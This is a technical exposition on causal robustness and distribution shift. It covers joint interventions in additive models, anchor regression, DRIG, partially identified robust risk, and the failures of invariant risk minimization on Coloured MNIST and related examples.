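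Testing every combination is often impractical. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 combined settings, but only 11 of these have at most one switch on. If the switches' effects are additive, testing those 11 is enough to predict the rest.

### Joint effects from single interventions

Hidden common causes are a further difficulty, even when every combination of values has occurred. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) examines when observational data and experiments on one variable at a time are enough to predict the effect of intervening on several variables at once.

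Their counterexample uses binary variables and can be described in terms of marketing, their motivating application. An advertisement reaches exactly those customers who are interested in a product, but nobody records who is interested. An email then goes to some of the customers who saw the advertisement. In model M, a customer buys only if she is interested, has seen both messages and has the money. Model M′ is the same, except that the advertisement has no effect on whether she buys.

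Without any experiment, everyone who gets the email has also seen the advertisement, so the models agree. They still agree if the company controls who sees the advertisement, because seeing it still determines who gets the email. They also agree if the company emails everybody, because the interested customers still see the advertisement and nobody else buys in either model.

Now the company emails everybody and shows the advertisement to nobody. Sales are zero in M. In M′, each customer is interested with probability p and, independently, has the money with probability p, so the customer buys with probability p², which is 1/4 when p = 1/2.

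The combination of an email and no advertisement did occur in training, when the company emailed everybody, but only among uninterested customers, who don't buy in either model. Seeing a combination of values in training is therefore not enough if the hidden cause had different values then than it will have under a future intervention.

Kekić and colleagues prove that prediction becomes possible under two assumptions. One is that the same combinations of values can occur in the observational data, in every single-variable experiment and under the joint intervention. The other is that the target is a sum

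Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + U,

where each hidden cause C_k influences only its own action A_k and the target, and all the hidden causes and noise terms are independent. The functions can be nonlinear, and the actions may influence each other.

Write do(a) when an experimenter sets a variable to a, and plain a when the variable merely happened to take that value. For two actions their result amounts to

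E[Y | do(a₁), do(a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂].

Intervening on A₁ removes the association between A₁ and C₁, which changes only the first term of the sum for Y, while intervening on A₂ changes only the second term. The formula adds both changes to the observational average.

For example, let Y = A₁ + C₁ + A₂ + C₂ and A_k = C_k + V_k, where all the C_k and V_k are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. When both actions happen to equal 1, the average of Y is 3, because each hidden cause then has an average of 1/2. Setting one action to 1 while the other happens to equal 1 gives an average of 2.5. The formula predicts 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2 for the joint intervention, which is correct.

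The result covers new combinations of interventions but not new combinations of values, so it doesn't solve the problem of the heater and the window. If all combinations of values have occurred, the formula still works when the actions themselves interact. An extra term A₁A₂ has the same value in all three averages, so it appears in the prediction 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 times, as it should. But the formula fails when the hidden causes interact. With an extra term C₁C₂, it predicts 3 when both actions are set to 2, while the true average is 4.

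If additivity holds only between groups of actions, one joint experiment per group plus the observational data is enough. Six actions in three pairs would require three experiments. Actions in the same group may interact freely and share hidden causes.

Kekić and colleagues tested the method on 100 random models that had five actions and satisfied the additivity assumption, and they matched the interventions to the observed ranges. With a million observations in each dataset, the method's error was close to that of a model trained directly on joint interventions. It clearly did better than both a model trained only on observational data and one trained on pooled observational and single-intervention data without a record of which action had been set. But it needed more than ten times as much data as direct training to reach similar accuracy, so a joint experiment may be cheaper where one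 is feasible.

Whether additivity is plausible depends on the field. Kekić and colleagues note that many drug combinations have roughly additive effects when the drugs have no specific interaction. But they also cite Brook, Sodhi and Bradshaw's *Synergies among extinction drivers under global change* (2008), which found that additive models systematically underestimated extinction risk because environmental threats often reinforce each other.

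### When agreement extends to an unseen condition

In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a more general version of the problem. In a concept modulation model, a condition a, such as an environment or a combination of treatments, determines the distribution of unobserved variables c, called concepts. The concepts then generate the observed data in the same way under every condition. Yi, Lu and colleagues ask whether two such models that produce identical data under all the training conditions also agree under a new one.

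Whether two models that agree in training also agree under a new condition depends on how the distribution of the concepts changes between conditions. Yi and colleagues measure this change by the attribute potential, log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), where a₀ is a reference condition from training. Under their assumptions, if two models agree in training, some translation τ maps one model's concepts to the other's and matches their potentials under every training condition. The models agree under a new condition if and only if τ also matches their potentials there.

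This criterion is exact, but by itself it isn't enough to determine when the match will extend. Yi and colleagues point out that if the effect of each condition is unrestricted, the effect at an unseen condition can change without altering any of the training data. Proposition 4.9 used the same freedom at the unseen timer setting.

Their positive result assumes that the potentials depend linearly on a known list of features φ(a), apart from a constant that doesn't involve c. Agreement then extends to every condition whose features are a weighted sum of the training features, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be negative or large. If φ(a) is a drug's dose, agreement at doses 0 and 1 implies agreement at dose 5, with weights −4 and 5, so the assumption already builds in strong extrapolation.

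For two switches with features (a₁, a₂), the new condition (1, 1) equals (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). The weights sum to 1, so agreement across the training conditions extends to the new one. If the feature list also contains the interaction a₁a₂, the new condition becomes (1, 1, 1), while the third feature is 0 in every training condition. No weighted sum of zeros gives 1, so agreement may fail. The training data can't show which list is right, because the two switches were never on together in training.

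If researchers know that switches interact only in pairs, they need to observe the system with all switches off, with each switch on alone, and with each pair on together. For ten switches, that is 56 of the 1,024 possible conditions.

Additivity here applies to logarithms of densities, so it differs from additivity of average effects. Without an interaction, the joint distribution must satisfy

p(c | 1, 1) ∝ p(c | 1, 0) · p(c | 0, 1) / p(c | 0, 0).

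If each switch shifts the mean of a Gaussian variable by 1 and leaves its variance alone, the formula correctly gives a shift of 2 when both are on. But two effects can be additive in the ordinary sense and still violate the assumption. For example, if the variance is 1 with both switches off and each switch adds independent noise of variance 1, the variance with both on is 3. The right-hand side of the formula, however, is constant in c, so it isn't a probability distribution.

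One natural case of additive potentials is a causal model in which the concepts are the causal variables. If two interventions replace different mechanisms and researchers have observed each intervention separately, the potential of the combined intervention is the sum of the two. Agreement therefore extends to the combination, even if the effects on the target are not additive.

The two interventions in the heater and window example also act on different variables, but the example does not meet Yi and colleagues' requirement that every concept value have positive density under every condition. If it did, some training data would have the heater on and the window closed, and would reveal the interaction. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes interventions that set a variable to a fixed value.

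## Shifts in directions that no training environment moved

In a linear model, the coefficients give a prediction at every input value, so inputs outside the training range cause no difficulty of their own. But the training environments may not determine all the coefficients. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how much robustness is still achievable in that case. Their model is

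X = A + η
Y = β·X + ξ

where X is a list of inputs, β is a list of coefficients, and β·X stands for β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ and so on. A is the shift that an environment applies to the inputs. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of A. They may be correlated with each other, so the model allows hidden common causes, and it also allows effects of the target among the inputs. It excludes interventions on the target or on the hidden causes. One training environment serves as a reference, with A = 0.

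### Which coefficients the training data determine

Suppose X₁ is the output of a heater and X₂ is the speed of a fan that draws in air from the next room, which may be warmer or colder. The training environments shift the heater's output but not the fan's speed. In the reference environment, the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best linear prediction of the temperature is X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.75.

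When the staff raise the heater's output by 3, the average temperature rises by 3, so β₁ = 1. No such comparison is available for the fan. Its slope of 0.5 may be its effect on the temperature, or it may arise because visitors both warm the room and turn up the fan. For any number t, the training data fit the model

Y = X₁ + tX₂ + ξ,

where the covariance between the fan's speed and ξ is 0.5 − t.

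The general argument takes any list of numbers α that is perpendicular to every training shift, so that α·A = 0. Then α·X = α·η, and the equation for Y can be rewritten as

Y = (β + α)·X + (ξ − α·η).

The new noise term ξ − α·η is independent of A and has the same distribution in every environment, so β + α fits the training data exactly as well as β. But the training data do determine the part of β that lies in the directions of A, because the average of XY differs between a shifted environment and the reference by the average of A(A·β).

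With d inputs, the training environments have to shift the inputs in d independent directions to determine all the coefficients. An environment that changes only the inputs' averages adds at most one direction, while one that changes their variances can add several.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, protects against larger shifts in the directions that the training environments moved. It uses an anchor, an observed variable that shifts the system from outside, such as a timer or an environment label. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the predictable part. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data.

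In the room with uncounted visitors, X = A + N_X + e and Y = X + N_Y + e, where the three noise terms have variance 1. (The letter γ now stands for the tuning parameter and no longer for the timer's effect.) Let the timer setting A be 1 or −1 equally often. The prediction bX has the error (1 − b)A + (1 − b)(N_X + e) + N_Y + e, so anchor regression minimises

γ(1 − b)² + 2(1 − b)² + 2(1 − b) + 2,

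which gives b = 1 + 1/(γ + 2).

Now suppose a future environment replaces A with some other shift that is independent of the noise and has a mean square of at most γ. The largest possible error of bX is then exactly the expression above, so minimising the training objective also minimises the worst-case error:

| γ | Slope from anchor regression | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of pooled least squares (slope 4/3) |
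|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.083 | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.99 | 12.67 |

With anchor regression the worst-case error levels off at 2, the error of the causal slope, while the error of least squares keeps growing.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* restates the general theorem, which holds for linear structural models, including those where the anchor acts on the target and on hidden variables. The guarantee covers future shifts that lie in the anchor's directions and whose second-moment matrix (the averages of squares and products) is at most γ times that of the training shifts.

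The guarantee doesn't require the causal coefficients to be identifiable. A shift A adds (β − b)·A to the error of a predictor with coefficients b. If A lies in the training directions, this term depends only on the part of β that the data determine. The rest is the error in the reference environment, which the data also determine. In the room with the fan, shifting the heater gives the same error for every value of t. Anchor regression predicts X₁ + 0.5X₂ there for every γ, even if the fan's true effect is −1, and this is the best choice as long as nobody shifts the fan.

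When the anchor is an environment label, the penalty depends only on each environment's average error, so it doesn't detect a change in the variance of A. DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), a method by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, uses changes in both means and variances. It minimises the error in the reference environment plus γ times the weighted average of the excess errors in the other environments. If A has variance 0 in the reference environment and mean 0 and variance 3 in another, the excess error of bX is 3(1 − b)², which pushes b towards the causal slope. DRIG's guarantee is exact in the same sense, but it requires a linear structural model and a reference environment where the second moments of the noise are no larger than in any other environment.

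### When a future shift has a new direction

Suppose someone changes the fan's speed by a random amount δ with mean 0 and mean square 9, independent of the noise. In the model with fan effect t, a predictor that puts weight b₂ on the fan has an additional error of (t − b₂)δ. Because t can be any number, the possible error has no upper limit.

Kostin and colleagues therefore assume a limit C on the length of β (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). In this room the identified part of β is (1, 0). If C = √2, then 1 + t² is at most 2, so t lies between −1 and 1. The largest additional mean squared error is then 9(1 + |b₂|)², which is 9 for a predictor that ignores the fan and 20.25 for one that gives it a weight of 0.5.

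They define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor as its largest error over all models that fit the training data and all shifts in the intervention class. For their linear model it equals

γ′(C_ker + |R′b|)² + γ(β_S − b)′M(β_S − b) + (error of b in the reference environment).

A prime after R or a bracket means transposition. The other symbols are:

- γ′ is the largest mean square of the shift in any new direction, here 9.
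- β_S is the part of β that the training data determine, here (1, 0).
- C_ker is the largest possible length of the undetermined part of β, √(C² − |β_S|²), here 1.
- R is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the new directions. |R′b| is therefore the length of the part of b that lies in them, here |b₂|.
- M is a matrix that describes the shifts along the training directions, and γ is their strength.

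The second and third terms are the same in every model that fits the data. Only the first depends on the undetermined part of β, and it is largest when that part has length C_ker and points opposite to the predictor's weights in the new directions. Kostin and colleagues call this term a non-identifiability penalty. Without it, the formula is the objective of anchor regression or DRIG, depending on M.

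### Abstaining in the new direction

Ignoring the fan raises the error in the reference environment from 0.75 to 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on γ′. This table assumes a weight of 1 on the heater throughout:

| γ′ | Best weight on the fan | Worst-case error, best weight | Worst-case error, weight 0.5 | Worst-case error, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
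| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 10 |

When γ′ is 0.5 or more, the best predictor gives the fan no weight, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining. This is because any nonzero weight, positive or negative, increases the penalty. A small positive weight b₂ reduces the reference error by about b₂ and raises the penalty by about 2γ′b₂, so it helps only if γ′ is below 0.5. Kostin and colleagues prove that abstaining is optimal in general above a threshold. Their formula gives a threshold of 1 for this room, which is sufficient but not necessary.

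Abstaining limits the error but does not stop it from growing. The models with t = 1 and t = −1 fit the training data equally well, but a change of δ in the fan's speed moves the temperature by δ in one and by −δ in the other, so any prediction is off by at least |δ| in one of them. The lowest achievable worst-case error therefore increases in proportion to γ′.

One more training environment that shifts the fan would remove the problem by determining t. A predictor with the correct weight on the fan would then have an error of 1 − t + t², which is at most 3 for t between −1 and 1, however strong the later shift. Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing the next experiment by looking for the intervention that would reduce the worst-case error most.

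Minimising the worst-case robust risk is a weaker goal than distribution generalisation as Christiansen and colleagues define it, which requires one predictor to be nearly optimal in every model that fits. Distribution generalisation fails here. If t = 1 and γ′ = 9, the abstaining predictor has an error of 10, while someone who knew t could achieve 0.975.

Both γ′ and C must come from outside the training data, although unlabelled inputs from the new environment can help estimate γ′. If the mean square of the fan's speed rises from 1 to 10, γ′ is 9. Temperature records from before the change can't provide C. Raising C_ker from 1 to 3 would raise the worst-case error of the abstaining predictor from 10 to 82. The decision to abstain depends less on C, because a larger C_ker only lowers the threshold, which is 1/(2C_ker) here.

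### A new direction need not be a new input

The undetermined direction is a single input in the room with the fan, but it combines both inputs in the earlier example of the undisturbed thermometer. Any increase in the heater's output X₁ raises that thermometer's reading X₂ by the same amount, so the training shifts all lie along (1, 1) and the data determine only that β₁ + β₂ = 1. Model M has coefficients (1, 0) and model M′ has (1/2, 1/2), and their difference is perpendicular to every training shift.

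With C = 1, the possible coefficients run from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose a future environment adds c degrees to the thermometer. The heater alone has an error of 1 if the true coefficients are (1, 0), but 1 + c² if they are (0, 1). The average of heater and thermometer has an error of 0.5 + c²/4 in both cases, as calculated earlier. It has the lowest worst-case error for every c because it gives no weight to the difference between the two inputs, which is the new direction.

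This is the same predictor that did badly when the thermometer stuck at 10. Someone who knows that X₂ is a thermometer can rule out (0, 1) and M′, and would use the heater alone if large errors in the reading were possible. A limit on the length of β gives less information, so it leads to a different choice.

### Tests on simulated data and gene expression

Kostin and colleagues first simulated data with 15 inputs and seven training environments, including one reference environment. The other six shifted the averages in six independent directions, leaving nine directions undetermined. They set the length of β to 10 and chose its undetermined part to be as unfavourable as possible.

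When test shifts stayed in the training directions, the errors of anchor regression and the new estimator levelled off, while the error of least squares rose steadily. When the test shifts also included two new directions, all the errors grew linearly, but those of anchor regression and least squares grew much faster than that of the new estimator, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum. This confirms the formulas but doesn't show how often such an unfavourable β would occur. The new estimator was also given the true value of γ′.

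The second test used measurements of gene activity in single cells, taken with and without experimental suppression of individual genes. There were 28 target genes, and the inputs for each were the three genes most strongly correlated with it. A training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three inputs. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that suppressed one of the other two inputs. Three training sets and four test sets make 12 configurations per target gene. The comparison included least squares, ICP, anchor regression, DRIG and the new estimator, with these results on average:

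- With no unseen directions, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors.
- As soon as the test set included unseen directions, both did worse than least squares. The new estimator did better, and its lead over them increased with the share of unseen directions.
- As the shifts became stronger, the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably, while that of the new estimator stayed fairly stable.

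Correlation between inputs can make a method that protects against one shift do worse than least squares under another. Suppose the natural fluctuations of heater and fan had a correlation of 0.5 and, in the model with t = 0, each had a covariance of 0.5 with ξ. Least squares in the reference environment would then give the fan a weight of 1/3. Anchor regression with a very large γ would hold the heater's coefficient at 1 and raise the fan's weight to 1/2. With C_ker = 1, this would raise the penalty for a new shift in the fan from 1.78γ′ to 2.25γ′.

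The choice of γ probably affects the comparison. Kostin and colleagues set γ = 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and their own estimator, a value suited to strong shifts in the training directions. With γ = 1, anchor regression would have matched least squares. The experiment also goes beyond the theory, which assumes that interventions add a shift independent of the noise. Suppressing a gene probably doesn't do that. This makes the new estimator's good results more encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee them for other data.

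### Causal regularisation

The guarantees so far assume a linear structural model. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear predictor but allows the mechanisms, including the target's, to be nonlinear and to differ between environments. Its method, causal regularisation, needs two training environments with finite second moments, and neither has to be a reference environment. Two technical conditions ensure that the solution exists and is unique.

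The difference between a predictor's errors in the two environments is a quadratic function of its coefficients. The method finds a point where this function's gradient is zero. It then minimises the average error over the two environments plus γ/2 times a penalty for distance from that point. The penalty grows faster in directions where the second moments of the inputs changed more between the environments.

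Berarducci and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case error over all distributions whose second moments are at most, in the matrix sense, the training average plus γ/2 times a measure of the change between the two environments. The proof is short because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments, and a Gaussian distribution with the largest permitted moments attains the bound.

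The theorem needs few assumptions because the second moments define the class. It does not guarantee that a future intervention falls inside that class. In the room with the fan, the mean square of the fan's speed is 1 in both training environments, so the class never includes a distribution where that mean square is 10, however large γ is.

As γ grows, the coefficients approach the causal ones only if the mean of the target Y given its parents is linear and the same in every environment. The average product of each input with the causal predictor's error must also stay the same across environments, and the second moments of the inputs must change in every direction. In one simulation where an intervention also shifted the target, the estimated limit was (0.44, −0.92), although the causal coefficients were (1, 0).

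Berarducci and colleagues also tested the method on gene activity, with one target gene, nine inputs and 417 interventions that were not in the training data. With the full training sample of 12,605 cells, least squares had lower error than their method for about 75% of the interventions, mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells from each training environment, least squares had lower error for only about 23%. By their approximate classification, the guarantee in the full-sample analysis covered 198 of the 417 interventions, fewer than half.

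### Synthetic environments

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* creates artificial environments by reweighting the cases in a single dataset according to their predicted values, so it needs no observed environments. It assumes that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X). The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same among cases with low predictions as among cases with high ones. The method penalises a candidate predictor if its error varies with the predicted value, for example if the error is 1 for cold rooms and 3 for warm rooms.

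The penalised objective can be interpreted as a worst-case error over reweightings of the cases, even if the data don't identify the causal function g₀. Other predictors can also have a constant error, so identifying g₀ requires an additional orthogonality condition.

Reweighting changes how often the observed input values occur, but it can't produce a new shift of the fan. If the variables in that room are jointly Gaussian, the error of X₁ + 0.5X₂ is independent of both inputs, so the penalty is zero. This predictor also has the lowest ordinary error, so the method returns it for any penalty weight. Its worst-case error at γ′ = 9 is still 21.

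When several observed environments are available, *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* adds the penalty to DRIG's objective, so that the two parts protect against different kinds of shift. This combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings on gene-expression data from the cell line that Berarducci and colleagues used.

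## Learned representations that look invariant in training

So far, the researcher has chosen the inputs from meaningful variables, such as a heater's output or a gene's activity. With photographs, the learner has to construct its own variables from the pixels, which gives it many more ways to look invariant in training.

IRM, which is meant for this situation, requires its output layer w to be optimal on top of the representation Φ in every training environment. With squared error, this constrains the mean of Y given Φ(X) = z only at values z that occur in more than one environment. If the camera in one country prints a date on every photograph and the camera in the other doesn't, no photograph occurs in both countries. The raw photographs therefore count as an invariant representation, and IRM gives the same predictor as ERM.

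### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1, the practical version of their method, on telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped the label of each image with probability 25%, so someone who read every digit correctly would be right 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green based on its final label, but made the colour contradict that label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

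| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour, so it did much worse than chance once the correlation between colour and label was reversed. IRMv1's accuracy came close to that of a model trained without colour.

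In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out a problem with how IRMv1 reached 66.9%. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 by looking at accuracy in the test environment as well as in training, but chose those for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error than ERM. But picking the setting with the best training objective would have produced a predictor that did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0.

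### Why two environments were enough

Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits, the digit class X₁ and the colour X₂. These bits and the label Y are each 1 or −1. Given Y, X₁ differs from Y with probability α, and X₂ independently differs from Y with probability β. Environments differ only in β. In Coloured MNIST, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.9.

A representation of two bits can only group the four possible inputs. If one input has a group to itself, the mean of Y in that group depends on β, so the representation isn't invariant. The remaining options are to put all four inputs together or to split them into two pairs:

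- Splitting by colour fails, because the mean of Y is 1 − 2β for one colour and −(1 − 2β) for the other.
- Splitting by whether the bits agree passes but is useless, because Y has mean 0 in both groups.
- Splitting by digit passes, with means of 1 − 2α and −(1 − 2α).

The only invariant predictors are therefore 0 and (1 − 2α)X₁. Any two different values of β are enough to rule out all other predictors, and these two predictors remain invariant at every value of β, including 0.9.

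This depends on the design of the experiment. The two training environments varied the same quantity as the test environment, and each contained every combination of digit and colour. If β had been 0.15 in both, colour would have passed the invariance test, like the undisturbed thermometer. If the label noise had also changed, the digit itself would have failed the test.

### A failure of the practical penalty

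The exact principle allows the output layer w to be any function, while IRMv1 only checks linear ones. Fixing a linear w at 1 loses nothing, because the representation can absorb any scale. With squared error, a predictor φ has zero penalty if the mean of φ(X)(φ(X) − Y) is zero in each environment. This is one equation per environment, whereas the exact principle imposes a condition at every value of the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether predictors that are not invariant could still have zero penalty.

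Kamath and colleagues show that they can. Consider predictors that change sign when both bits do. Let u be the prediction when both bits are 1, and v the prediction when the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is −1. The penalty is zero if

u²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + v²(α + β − 2αβ) = u(1 − α − β) + v(β − α).

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so if it holds at two values of β, it holds at all of them. Two of the solutions are the invariant predictors, u = v = 0 and u = v = 1 − 2α. If α is below about 0.146, there are two more solutions, both with u + v = 1/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.1, one of these is u = 0.956 and v = 0.294, so the prediction depends on colour.

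If the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, this solution has the lowest training error of the four. IRMv1 approaches it as the weight on the penalty grows. These are the mean squared errors:

| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 with a very large penalty | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1 |

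(Kamath and colleagues report half the squared error. They print 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the predictor they give has 0.30.)

IRMv1 does worse than ERM when the colours are reversed. More training environments of the same kind don't help, because the extra solution has zero penalty at every β. That solution also has the lowest training error of the four as long as the average β stays below about 0.28. The damage is limited because all the predictors in the table except 0 have the same sign as X₁, so they classify 90% of cases correctly in every environment and only the sizes of their predictions are wrong.

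The original experiment avoided this problem because its label noise was α = 0.25, where the extra solutions don't exist and IRMv1 with a large penalty agrees with exact IRM. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with α = 0.1, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test error as ERM.

### A failure of the principle itself

Even exact IRM can choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. X₁ takes each value with probability 1/3. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 and 1 each have probability 1/3 − θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The label is 1 or −1, and in every environment its mean is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The label's joint dependence on X₁ and X₂ varies across environments so that no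 predictor using both is invariant.

The predictor 0.3X₁ has a mean squared error of 0.94 in every environment, while 0.3X₂ has an error of 0.94 + 0.18θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0, and the error of 0.3X₂ rises towards 1.

This happens even though the whole conditional distribution of Y given X₂ is invariant across all environments. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of Y and the representation to be invariant would lead to the right choice here, but would be too strict whenever label frequencies change. The failure is much milder than the earlier ones because an exactly invariant predictor is the best function of its representation in every environment, so it never does worse than the best constant guess.

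### When a few environments determine the rest

In both examples, the predictors that were exactly invariant in training were also invariant in the unseen environments. Kamath and colleagues ask when this holds in general. They index environments by a parameter θ, which may be a list of numbers, and consider how the probability of each combination of input and label depends on θ.

Continuity is too weak an assumption. For example, the label noise could stay at 25% for every θ up to 1/4 and then start to rise. It would then be the same in all training environments with θ below 1/4, even if there were infinitely many of them. Kamath and colleagues therefore assume that the probabilities are analytic in θ, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, which rules out this example.

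If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and θ ranges over a connected open set, then almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM (Proposition 8). "Almost any" means that the exceptional pairs have zero volume. The proof considers each way of grouping the inputs, of which there are finitely many. If a grouping is not invariant throughout the family, the pairs of environments in which it looks invariant have zero volume, and combining finitely many such sets still gives zero volume.

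This argument fails for IRMv1's penalty because there are infinitely many real-valued predictors, each of which may look invariant at a different pair of environments. The corresponding result for the penalty requires training environments that fill a region of positive volume in the parameter space. Exact IRM also needs such a region if there are infinitely many possible inputs, as with images with continuous pixel values. The result that two environments suffice therefore doesn't apply to realistic images.

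It also doesn't determine how much data is needed. With unlimited data, colour error rates of 20% and 21% are as good as 20% and 10%. With finite data, detecting the difference with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level takes about 200 images per environment for 20% and 10%, but about 25,600 for 20% and 21%. Even a truly invariant predictor will usually have slightly different conditional means in two finite samples, and so violate the exact constraint.

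### More varying features than environments

The two-bit examples have only one feature whose relation to the label varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study what happens when there are many. In their model, the label y is 1 with a fixed probability η and −1 otherwise. It determines the distribution of two groups of unobserved features:

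z_c is Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and covariance σ_c²I
z_e is Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and covariance σ_e²I

Here I is the identity matrix, so the features in each group are independent given the label. The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, but μ_e and σ_e² differ between environments. The learner observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is the same in every environment and never maps two different sets of features to the same x. The intended predictor uses all of z_c and none of the environmental features, z_e.

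The theorem covers the linear case, where f and the representation are both linear, with m training environments and k environmental features. If m ≤ k and the vectors μ_e of the training environments are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the exact IRM constraint while using k + 1 − m dimensions of environmental features. A predictor built on this representation has strictly lower classification error and logistic loss than the intended predictor, so it does better on the IRM objective.

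For example, let y = 1 for cows and −1 for camels. One feature describes the animal's shape and has mean y and variance 1 in every country. Two other features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, also have variance 1. Greenness has mean 2y in the first country and 0 in the second, while brightness has mean 0 in the first and 2y in the second. So greenness distinguishes cows from camels only in the first country, and brightness does so only in the second.

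The sum s of greenness and brightness has mean 2y and variance 2 in both countries. For a Gaussian feature like this, with equally common labels, the log-odds of a cow are twice the mean for cows times the feature's value, divided by the variance, which is 2s in both countries. A predictor based on shape and s therefore satisfies the IRM constraint and is right 96% of the time, compared with 84% for shape alone. In a third country where greenness has mean −2y and brightness has mean 0, its accuracy falls to 28%, while shape alone still gives 84%.

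In general, the construction needs a direction p in which p·μ_e is the same multiple of σ_e² in every training environment. This gives m linear equations in k unknowns, which have a solution if m ≤ k and the means are linearly independent.

The learner can even drop all the intended features. Let c be the largest possible value of this common multiple when p has length 1. A predictor that uses only p·z_e has lower classification error than the intended predictor in every environment where σ_e·c exceeds |μ_c|/σ_c and 2σ_e·c·|μ_c|/σ_c is at least |log(η/(1 − η))| (Theorem 5.3). The second condition always holds when the labels are equally common. In the example, σ_e·c is √2 and |μ_c|/σ_c is 1, and the background alone gives 92% accuracy.

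The other part of the theorem says that if m > k, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a nonzero output layer ignores the environmental features. It requires two conditions. Write the mean μ_a of one environment as a weighted sum of the means of k others, with weights wᵢ. The weights must not add up to 1, and the ratio

(σ_a² − Σwᵢσᵢ²) / (1 − Σwᵢ)

must differ between at least two environments. The first condition rules out redundant environments. In the example, a country where greenness and brightness both have mean y lies halfway between the first two, and s still has mean 2y there. A country where both have mean 2y would rule out s.

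With k + 1 environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation. This relation gives the same ratio for every environment, so the second condition always fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues are therefore slightly too optimistic when they say that violations of these conditions have zero volume, so that IRM succeeds exactly when m exceeds k.

The conclusion can also fail in this case. Let k = 1 and m = 2, and let the intended feature have mean 2y and variance 1. The environmental feature has mean y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2.5y and variance 2 in the second. The sum of the two features has mean 3y and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 4.5y and variance 3 in the second, so its log-odds are three times its value in both. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and it is more accurate than the intended feature in both environments. One more environment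 would generally rule it out. If the variances are all equal, k + 1 suitable environments are enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a simulation with three intended and six environmental features. The intended features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental ones allowed 99.8% in training conditions. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed in the same way when the environmental means changed sign. IRM did much better with more than six environments, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

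### Predictors that switch rules outside the training data

With a nonlinear representation, adding environments no longer has this effect, because the representation can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training environment's mean for the environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. The representation returns only z_c inside the balls and both z_c and z_e outside them. The output layer uses the weights that ERM would give to all the features. The resulting predictor is the intended one inside the balls and the ERM predictor everywhere else.

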